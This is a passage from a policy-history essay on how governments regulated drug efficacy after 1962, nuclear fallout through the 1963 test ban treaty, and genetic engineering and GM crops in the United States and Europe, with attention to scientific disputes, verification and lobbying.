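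Grabowski and colleagues identified a weakness in the first part of this argument. Peltzman's equation included only demand, so anything else that changed after 1962 would look like an effect of the law. For example, chemists might have used up the easiest discoveries, or better safety tests might have made research more expensive. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide itself had made doctors and companies more cautious, and that the number of new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

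To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies faced similar scientific conditions but looser rules in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They assumed that regulation had caused none of the British decline, which probably made their estimate of its effect in America too low. They still found that the amendments had multiplied the cost of developing a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. The law therefore reduced innovation, as Peltzman had argued, but it caused only part of the decline, all of which he had attributed to it.

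Peltzman's claim that few useless drugs had been on sale is harder to defend. The 1962 law also applied to drugs approved since 1938, and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. By 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many were combinations of older ingredients, which his main analysis excluded.

At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had remained stable. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined to judge which drugs were valuable, but he mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, studied the question in detail and concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier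 access to new drugs than it had lost through side effects. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau conceded that some drugs available abroad offered potential gains. But practolol also showed the risk of early approval. It damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

Congress kept the effectiveness rule. Seidman suggests that legislators tend to pay more attention to people harmed by an approved drug, who can testify at a hearing, than to people who die because a useful drug arrives late or never exists. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

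## Radioactive fallout and the 1963 test ban treaty

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and radioactive dust fell all over the world. No country could keep the dust out on its own, as it could a dangerous medicine, so stopping it required an agreement between military rivals who expected each other to cheat. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which they continued for decades.

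### How fallout reached children

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium into lighter atoms, many of them radioactive. The radioactive atoms that later fall to the ground are called fallout. Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, threw debris into the stratosphere, where some of it stayed for years before rain and snow brought it down.

Strontium-90 in fallout loses half its radioactivity in 29 years. Because it is chemically similar to calcium, it follows the same path into the body. Grass takes it up from the soil, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. Growing bones and teeth absorb it, and it irradiates the body from within, as Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* explains. Scientists feared that it would cause bone cancer and leukaemia, a cancer that starts in the bone marrow. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*,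 a booklet for families in St. Louis, attributed about half of the strontium-90 in people's diet to milk.

The danger of fallout became widely known after 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Ash fell on some 80 people from Rongelap Atoll, and many suffered vomiting, skin burns and hair loss. American ships evacuated them about two days later. In all, the fallout exposed more than 230 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

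Castle Bravo fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. But the treaty came nine years later. Nobody disputed that heavy fallout made people ill, but there was disagreement about whether the far smaller doses everyone else received were harmless, as the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) said. The AEC was responsible for both developing nuclear weapons and protecting the public from radiation.

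### Lewis's estimate and the threshold dispute

Edward Lewis, a Caltech geneticist who studied fruit flies, made the most widely cited early estimate of the risk. Caron (2003), in *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, describes how he compared four groups of people: survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, patients who had received X-rays for arthritis of the spine, infants who had received them for an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists. In each group he compared the number of extra leukaemia cases with the estimated dose. The rates were similar, at about two extra cases a year for every million people per rad, a unit of absorbed radiation:

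extra cases per year = 0.000002 × population × accumulated dose in rads

Lewis published the estimate in *Science* in May 1957 and presented it to a congressional committee in June. He expected that once fallout had accumulated at the current rate, it would cause about ten leukaemia deaths a year in the United States. The formula gives this figure for a population of 170 million exposed to 0.03 rads each, the dose from thirty years of fallout at 0.001 rads a year. Lewis called this a minute fraction of the population but added that "it does correspond to somebody".

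The formula assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk. AEC scientists assumed there was a threshold, a dose below which radiation did no harm, as with many poisons. Lewis based his assumption partly on genetics. Radiation caused mutations in fruit flies in direct proportion to the dose, and a mutation in a body cell might start a cancer. But he had only one small set of human data for doses below 100 rads. He told Congress that a threshold might exist, but that assuming a straight-line relationship between dose and risk was "the only prudent course".

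Government scientists disputed the low-dose evidence. Shields Warren, a former head of the AEC's biology division, said it was not statistically significant. Austin Brues of Argonne National Laboratory argued in 1958 that some survivors far from the explosions had suffered radiation sickness, so they must have received higher doses than Lewis assumed. A. W. Kimball, a statistician at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that Lewis had labelled his 90 per cent confidence limits as 95 per cent. He concluded that the data could establish neither the shape of the curve at low doses nor a threshold.

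Miriam Finkel, also at Argonne, injected mice with strontium-90 and proposed a threshold for humans of 5 to 15 microcuries. *The effects of strontium-90 on mice*, a 1959 reply that the chemist Linus Pauling co-wrote, compared that threshold with an average of about 0.0002 microcuries from fallout at the time and a predicted 0.02 if testing continued. These amounts would pose no danger to the average person if Finkel was right, but would cause some cancers if there was no threshold.

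Kimball's criticism was sound, but it left policymakers to decide what to do without proof. Ernest Pollard, a biophysicist at Yale, told the committee that wrongly assuming there was no threshold would do little damage, whereas wrongly relying on one could be disastrous. Warren preferred to base policy on what he thought most probable, that a threshold existed. The geochemist Harrison Brown wanted those who favoured testing to prove it safe, while Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, challenged him to prove that the risk was considerable. The leaded petrol case had involved the same disagreement over the burden of proof. Later evidence favoured Lewis. Caron reports that scientific committees in 1990 and 1994 found a roughly straight-line relationship between dose and risk for several cancers, though researchers still disagree about the lowest doses.

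### Pauling's petition

Pauling used Lewis's formula to turn a small individual risk into a number of deaths. In 1958 he calculated that each year of testing would eventually kill 8,000 people worldwide through leukaemia alone. Lewis thought this was too high because Pauling had applied the American rate of exposure to the whole world, although most fallout stayed in the northern hemisphere.

On 15 May 1957 Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, and it eventually had 11,021 signatures from 49 countries. Pauling claimed that it represented most of the world's scientists, but the historian Robert Divine found that most leading American scientists had not signed.

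Libby compared the risk from fallout with that of living in a brick house, since some bricks are slightly radioactive. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, said that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Such comparisons could be true for the average person, and Pauling could still be right that a tiny risk to billions of people means many deaths. The comparisons also did not address whether a government had the right to impose that risk on people in other countries.

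George Beadle, who headed Caltech's biology division, observed that scientists' views of the fallout hazard tended to follow their views on nuclear weapons. Those who thought a larger arsenal would prevent war called the hazard insignificant, and those who thought it would cause war tended to exaggerate the scientific case. The members of an epistemic community, as Haas described it, share a policy aim, and these scientists did not.

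### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists measure strontium-90 in children's milk teeth. A tooth retains strontium from when it formed, so a tooth lost at age seven indicates exposure around birth. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, began collecting teeth that December. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. According to Washington University's Becker Medical Library, the committee collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and nearly 300,000 by 1970.

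The US Public Health Service paid for a laboratory, which according to the Missouri Encyclopedia did not begin work until 1961. Louise Reiss, the doctor who directed the tooth collection, published the first results in *Science* that November, and Harold Rosenthal and colleagues published more in 1963. In these early results, teeth from children born in 1949 contained 0.18 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, and teeth from children born in 1957 contained 2.56, about 14 times as much.

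Like Patterson's work on lead, the survey measured exposure, not harm. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity to understand* notes that the researchers did not follow the children's later health. But the survey confirmed, in a form parents could easily understand, that strontium-90 from the bombs was entering children's bodies in increasing amounts.

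The dates cast doubt on the claim in The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) that the survey persuaded President Kennedy to sign the treaty. The survey's best-known finding, reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The researchers could not have known this in 1963, because children born that year did not lose their milk teeth until about 1969. The Bulletin also reports that Eric Reiss, Louise's husband, presented survey results to the Senate in support of the treaty, but negotiations had ended by then. The survey may have added to public concern and helped to win votes for ratification, but there is little sign that it caused the treaty.

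### Could anyone detect a secret test?

Evidence of harm gave governments a reason to stop testing, but each also needed evidence that it could detect a rival's secret tests. Otherwise, a government that obeyed the treaty might fall behind in weapons. Arms control treaties, which some people propose as a model for governing AI, therefore depend on both kinds of evidence.

Scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the technical arguments over a comprehensive test ban, Richards and Zavales (1996) report that the scientists soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and under water. Air-pressure waves, radio signals and radioactive debris reveal an explosion in the atmosphere, and sound waves reveal one in the ocean. A deep underground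 test releases no debris, so the only evidence is the shaking of the ground, which can resemble that of a small earthquake.

The scientists hoped to tell underground explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every seismic station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down. But background vibration often hides this first movement. The scientists also had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a small American test in September 1957 called Rainier.

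The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) would require about 650 stations. The conference accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. This network was supposed to identify 90 per cent of underground events of five kilotons or more. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain unexplained, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

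This agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 the Americans announced that underground tests in Nevada the previous October had produced weaker signals than expected. They now thought the network could reach 90 per cent only for explosions of about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, calculated that a country could reduce a bomb's signal by a factor of up to 300 by exploding it in a large underground cavity. A White House panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic.

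Soviet scientists objected that the Americans had included readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens seismic waves. These readings made the explosions look smaller, which increased the number of earthquakes that might be confused with explosions.

The American estimates were much too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales report that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists could not distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion turned out to be about zero a year, compared with Romney's estimate of 100 to 500. Part of the error came from the formula that converted an explosion's yield (Y, in kilotons) into its seismic magnitude (m):

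m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y

According to this formula, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for a typical test in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, where the rock transmitted the waves better. Seismologists also found a more reliable way to identify explosions. An explosion's surface waves are several times weaker than those of an earthquake with equally strong deeper waves. Seismologists published important evidence for this in 1963, too late to affect the negotiations.

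These doubts had some technical basis, although some of the people who emphasized them, including Teller, opposed a ban for other reasons. In December 1961, for example, seismologists calculated that an American test 350 metres underground had occurred at a depth of 130 kilometres, which would have led inspectors to classify it as an earthquake. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, helped present the theory of hidden explosions to the Soviet delegation. Scientists could estimate how many small tests a country might hide, but whether that number was acceptable was a political question.

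### From the moratorium to Moscow

Formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958, and within days all three powers had stopped testing. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* explains that the Americans wanted a means of verification in the treaty, while the Soviets wanted to agree on the treaty first. The Soviet government feared that foreign inspectors would be spies. The American government feared that secret tests would be easy in such a closed society. The two sides made these offers on inspections in the Soviet Union:

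| Date | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 a year | No fixed number |
| March 1961 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| After the Cuban crisis of October 1962 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 or 3 a year |

The moratorium was voluntary, so either side could end it without breaking a treaty. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961 with a series of tests it had clearly been preparing for some time. In October it exploded a bomb of more than 50 megatons, the most powerful in history. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet test and in the atmosphere in April 1962. Countries tested more nuclear weapons in 1962 than in any previous year. Fallout rose sharply, and some scientists warned that the milk supply might need protection from radioactive iodine.

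In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Both then became more willing to compromise, but they still could not agree on inspections. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty, and a comprehensive ban would probably have lacked that support even if the Soviets had accepted more inspections.

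On 2 July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not require an underground moratorium as well. Talks in Moscow began on 15 July, and within ten days the negotiators had completed a text based on a Western draft of August 1962. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty also banned any underground test that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It provided for no inspectors and relied on each country's own instruments to detect violations.

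The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on certain conditions, including an extensive programme of underground tests. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect in October.

Fallout declined greatly, but testing did not. Over the next three decades, six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. France and China refused to sign, and both later tested in the atmosphere. China exploded its first bomb in 1964 and conducted the world's last atmospheric test in 1980.

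### Fear, interest and detection

Public fear of fallout helps explain why governments wanted at least a partial ban and why the treaty forbade tests that sent debris abroad, but it explains the timing less well. President Eisenhower offered to ban tests in the lower atmosphere and the ocean in April 1959, two years after Lewis's article, and Khrushchev refused. The fallout of 1962 increased the pressure, but the final obstacle was the Soviet demand for a moratorium on underground tests. Khrushchev dropped it after the Cuban missile crisis, when a draft treaty already existed. This timing fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window better than a gradual response to evidence of harm.

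The ban also served the interests of the countries that negotiated it. The United States and the Soviet Union had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, and American strategy was moving away from very large warheads. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, argues that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. This could make the treaty attractive to countries that already had such weapons, but the treaty could not restrain France or China, which did not sign it.

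Underground testing was the substitute for atmospheric testing. American weapons laboratories developed it partly because of concern about fallout, which had forced them to wait up to three weeks for favourable winds. The Soviet Union did not test underground until October 1961, so Eisenhower's 1959 offer would have left the United States with an alternative that the Soviets had not yet tried. By 1963 both countries could give up atmospheric tests and continue developing weapons, which may help explain why Khrushchev accepted terms he had earlier rejected.

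The treaty's scope largely matched what countries could detect, but this cannot show whether fear of fallout or ease of detection mattered more, because the debris that made atmospheric tests harmful also revealed them. The exception was space, where the treaty banned tests even though an American panel had warned in 1962 that they would be difficult to detect.

Later events suggest that the difficulty of detecting underground tests was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests to the standard the United States had demanded in 1963, but the superpowers continued testing for more than twenty years. Governments did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, after the Cold War, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

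## Genetic engineering in the United States and Europe

Biologists warned in 1974 about genetic engineering experiments that hardly anyone had yet done, whereas fallout had made people ill before governments began to negotiate about it. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to genetic engineering. American biologists paused some of their own work and then accepted detailed rules as a condition of their grants. Congress debated a law but did not pass one. European governments passed laws covering laboratories and crops, and they tightened the crop rules without evidence that any approved crop had harmed anyone.

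### The moratorium and Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They cut out a piece with enzymes, splice it into a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies it whenever the cell divides. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, made the method work in 1973. Within a year they and their colleagues were copying toad genes in bacteria.

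The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people.

In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. The signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks with few data. As far as anyone knows, biologists observed the moratorium. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the response to the new technology remarkably swift.

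About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the discussion was about laboratory safety. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, promoted the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for damages if a laboratory worker fell ill. Several participants later remembered this warning as a turning point.

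Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the conference's conclusions that June in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*. They wrote that most work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that scientists should continue to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from very dangerous pathogens.

### How the NIH guidelines worked

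The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory run with care, to P4, with airlocks, sealed cabinets and showers for everyone leaving. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain so weakened that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals and people.

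The two barriers multiply each other's effect. Suppose that one bacterium in a million escapes from a laboratory using an EK2 strain. A litre of dense culture holds about 10¹² bacteria, so the expected number of survivors outside is

10¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01

The guidelines required more containment the closer the source of the DNA was to humans, because it might contain undiscovered viruses that could infect us. For experiments that copied random fragments of an organism's DNA, the requirements included these:

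| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as toads | P2 and EK2 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

NIH also forbade some work outright, including any deliberate release into the environment.

The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants. The penalty for breaking them was loss of funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients abroad without permission, and NIH withdrew some of his grants. Companies that took no federal money could ignore the rules, though most said they would follow them.

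The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed the first American law on genetic engineering in February 1977. Harvard University had wanted to build a P3 laboratory in 1976, and the council suspended such research while a panel of residents studied it. The panel decided that the research could go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The council's law made the NIH guidelines and these safeguards binding on everyone in the city, including companies.

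### Why Congress passed nothing

In 1977 the Carter administration asked Congress for a law extending the guidelines to the whole country, and members introduced more than a dozen bills that year and the next. They disagreed about who should enforce the rules and whether cities could adopt stricter ones. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission and would have let local rules stand. Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health department to enforce the rules, with federal rules overriding most local ones.

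This disagreement gave opponents time to organise. Biologists who had accepted guidelines feared that a statute would be slow to change when the evidence changed, and that officials would start deciding which experiments were worth doing. The American Society for Microbiology coordinated the lobbying. In June 1977, 137 scientists at a Gordon Conference on nucleic acids signed an open letter against the bills. At the same annual meeting four years earlier, biologists had first asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

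Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977, citing new research by Cohen. A revised House bill passed committee in 1978 but never reached a floor vote. That June, Kennedy and five other senators asked the health secretary to rely on his existing powers.

### Evidence that lowered the estimates

Cohen's research suggested that the experiments might not be creating anything new. He and Shing Chang reported that bacteria could cut and join foreign DNA inside their cells, using an enzyme that some bacteria make. If this also happened in nature, many of the combinations that people feared had already arisen during evolution. Critics replied that Cohen had treated the cells chemically to make them take up DNA and that he had not observed the process in nature.

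More important evidence came from a meeting of about 50 infectious disease specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They reviewed what doctors knew about K-12, which laboratories had grown since 1922. Volunteers who swallowed it excreted it within days. Researchers had also tried and failed to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes from bacteria that cause dysentery. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium must survive stomach acid, attach to the gut, resist the body's defences and spread to other people, and one inserted gene was very unlikely to supply all these abilities. The chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told NIH that the participants agreed that inserting genes could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

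Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested one of the original fears, that bacteria carrying the DNA of an animal virus could infect animals. They chose polyoma because it infects mice so readily that even a trace of it would be detected. In a P4 laboratory, they and their colleagues inserted the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, fed or injected the bacteria into mice, and checked the mice for infection. They reported in *Science* in 1979 that mice given live bacteria with the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected. In a second set of experiments, they used a bacterial virus to carry the DNA. When it carried two copies end to end, some injected mice became infected, although polyoma itself was far more infectious.

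Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* that this second result had confirmed a hazard, because viral DNA now had a new route into animals. They also doubted that one mouse virus could represent every possible experiment. NIH found the results reassuring. Its January 1979 revision exempted about a third of experiments, and a year later it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest containment level.

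### Wright and Krimsky's objection

Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the evidence did not justify such a large change. She compared the transcripts of the Falmouth meeting with Gorbach's letter. Participants had agreed that K-12 would not cause an epidemic, but they had also discussed whether it could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria, or harm an individual by producing a hormone in the gut. Gorbach's letter emphasized the point they agreed on, which was what Congress and the press heard. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge panel, made a similar criticism in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). In his view, scientists first narrowed the issue to a technical question and then answered it with few experiments.

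Both also cited commercial interests. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and in September 1978 the company announced that bacteria had made human insulin. Universities and companies warned that business would move to Europe if American rules were stricter. Wright thought this competition helped relax the rules in both the United States and Europe.

The dates partly support her. Scientists were lobbying against the bills before the Falmouth meeting, and Rowe and Martin published after the bills had failed. Britain's government had the same evidence, but in 1978 it required everyone, including companies, to notify the authorities before doing genetic engineering work. It did not need a new statute, because a 1974 law on safety at work already gave it the power. The reassuring data therefore did not rule out a binding rule. In the United States, scientists defeated the bills in a divided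 Congress, when no accident had put pressure on legislators.

But Britain relaxed its containment levels too, and the Falmouth experts' prediction has held up for almost fifty years. The data are a good reason for the lower containment levels, but lobbying explains the lack of a statute better than the data do. Haas's theory applies here in an unexpected way, because a fairly united group of experts used its influence to prevent legislation on the subject.

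### American crops under existing laws

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to use genetically modified (GM) organisms outdoors. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which held that existing laws were sufficient and that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics rather than by how it was made. The Department of Agriculture would use its powers over plant pests, the EPA its powers over pesticides, and the FDA its powers over food.

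Some of these laws fitted genetic engineering awkwardly. The Department of Agriculture could require permits for most GM plants because scientists had made them using DNA from a bacterium or virus that attacks plants. When the Scotts company made a herbicide-tolerant grass without such DNA, the department concluded in 2011 that it had no authority over the grass. Since 1992, the FDA has treated most GM foods like other foods, and companies consult the agency about safety voluntarily.

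The *New York Times* reported in 2001 that Monsanto executives had visited Vice President George Bush in 1986 to ask for regulation, because they thought consumers would not trust unregulated crops. Their request resembles Stigler's account of how industries obtain rules that suit them. American farmers began planting GM soya and maize widely in 1996, and within four years about half the country's soya was GM.

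### The European directives and the halt in approvals

Unlike the United States, the European Community made genetic modification itself the trigger for regulation. In April 1990 it adopted one directive on GM microbes in laboratories and factories and another on releasing GM organisms into the environment. Anyone who wanted to release a GM organism had to submit a risk assessment and obtain consent, whatever the organism's characteristics. Consent in one country allowed a product to be sold throughout the Community, but other governments could object and force a vote, and a safeguard clause let a country temporarily ban a product on the basis of new evidence of risk.

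No GM crop was on sale anywhere when the European Community adopted its rules in 1990. One motive was to keep the common market together, because Denmark had banned most releases of GM organisms in 1986 and other countries were drafting their own laws. The rules were also easy to adopt because no farmers yet depended on the crops. Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control at this stage.

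The system began to fail in 1996. That March, after officials had said for years that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). In the autumn the first American GM soya arrived in Europe, mixed with ordinary soya. In January 1997 the European Commission approved a GM maize that almost every member state had declined to support, and Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned it.

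The European Community approved no GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004, when the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn. The halt had no legal basis. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place.

Governments passed stricter laws in the meantime. A 2001 directive replaced the earlier directive on releases and referred explicitly to the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious possible harm before the science is certain. The new directive limited approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after approval. Two 2003 regulations required labels on food with more than 0.9 per cent GM content and records of GM products at every stage from farm to shop.

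### The Cartagena Protocol and the WTO

Governments also wrote precaution into a treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which they adopted in Montreal in January 2000 and which took effect in 2003. An exporter must obtain the importing country's agreement before first sending GM seeds or other living GM organisms for release there. That country may refuse even if the science is too uncertain to establish how large the risk is. A lighter procedure applies to GM grain for food, feed or processing, a concession to the United States, Canada, Argentina and three other exporters that had resisted the treaty. The United States has not joined the protocol.

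In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on food safety and plant and animal health lets a country choose its level of protection but requires it to base its measures on a risk assessment. If there isn't enough evidence for a risk assessment, the country may take provisional measures while it looks for more.

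The WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that the halt and the handling of 24 of the 27 disputed applications had each caused "undue delay". It also ruled against bans in six member states. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the banned products and found no reason to ban them, so those governments could not say the evidence was insufficient. The panel declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because some WTO members had not joined it.

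The panel objected to governments that ignored their own procedure. It did not decide whether GM foods were safe or whether the EU's approval law was itself illegal, though many people read the ruling as a defeat for precaution. The EU had already resumed approving GM imports when the panel ruled, and opposition to growing the crops continued. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy, and 17 of the 28 did so throughout their territory.

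### Why Europe made rules without shown harm

Two well-known claims of harm added little to the evidence. In 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, but the Royal Society found his experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. In 1999 a laboratory study found that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars, but later field studies found that most caterpillars encountered too little of it to cause significant harm.

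BSE, the usual explanation for European caution, does not fully account for it. The first directives came six years before the crisis, and countries' positions poorly matched their experience of the disease. Britain had by far the most cases, but its government did not join the 1999 declaration, while Austria, one of the firmest opponents of GM crops, did not find an infected cow until 2001. BSE did give people a reason to distrust official assurances about food, and surveys by George Gaskell and colleagues found that opposition to GM food rose in most of Europe between 1996 and 1999.

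In Britain, distrust seems to have had its effect through supermarkets. The Iceland chain removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger rivals followed within about a year. Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins argued in a 2003 article in the *European Journal of Political Research* that this split the industry. A few large chains dominated food sales in much of northern Europe. They had little to gain from GM ingredients, because these did not make food noticeably cheaper or better, and they could lose customers to a competitor that avoided them. As with catalytic converters and leaded petrol, companies with no stake in the product weakened those that had one. American campaigners never divided seed companies, farmers and retailers in this way.

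Farmers' interests are another possible explanation. The economists Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson used a model of world trade to calculate that European farmers could gain from a ban, because it kept out cheaper crops from countries that used the technology. American maize exports to the EU almost disappeared after 1998. But Europe continued to import large quantities of approved GM soya for its livestock, so protecting farmers was at most part of the reason. The EU's voting rules probably mattered more, because a minority of governments could block approvals, and unapproved products stayed off the market.

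### The case for precaution

A rule made before anyone has shown harm can be reasonable. Seeds and pollen spread, so a government may be unable to recall a plant that proves harmful, whereas it can lift a ban at any time. Europe also lost little by waiting, because it already produced more food than it could sell. The first GM crops mainly benefited seed companies and farmers, so shoppers who gained nothing from them could rationally refuse even a very small risk. Finally, companies had carried out most of the safety studies, and the absence of known harm is weaker evidence of safety when few independent scientists have looked for it.

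Britain used the delay to study how GM crops affected farmland wildlife. Between 1999 and 2003, government-funded scientists planted conventional beet, oilseed rape and maize side by side with GM varieties that tolerated powerful weedkillers, in about 60 to 70 fields per crop. Fields of GM beet and rape had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies than the conventional fields, while GM maize fields had more weeds and more of some insects. The scientists attributed the differences to the weedkillers rather than the inserted genes. A regulator that considered only food safety would have missed this effect. In 2004 the government refused to support cultivation of the beet and rape and accepted the maize with conditions.

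The evidence on food safety now favours the American position. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no sign that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones, though it called herbicide-resistant weeds a major problem for farmers. Precaution also caused problems outside Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage, citing health risks and the possible loss of exports to Europe.

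### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that plants made this way were subject to the GM directive. Plant breeders objected that the directive exempted older methods that use radiation or chemicals to alter DNA at random.

The Commission proposed a separate law in 2023. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026), the Council, where the member states vote, adopted it on 21 April 2026. The European Parliament approved it without amendment on 17 June. Lithuania's Ministry of Environment explains in *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026) that plants fall into category 1 if their genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or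 through conventional breeding. The law treats category 1 plants much like ordinary crops once a national authority has checked that they qualify. Category 2 plants face stricter requirements. According to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, countries may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category. The law will apply two years after it enters into force.

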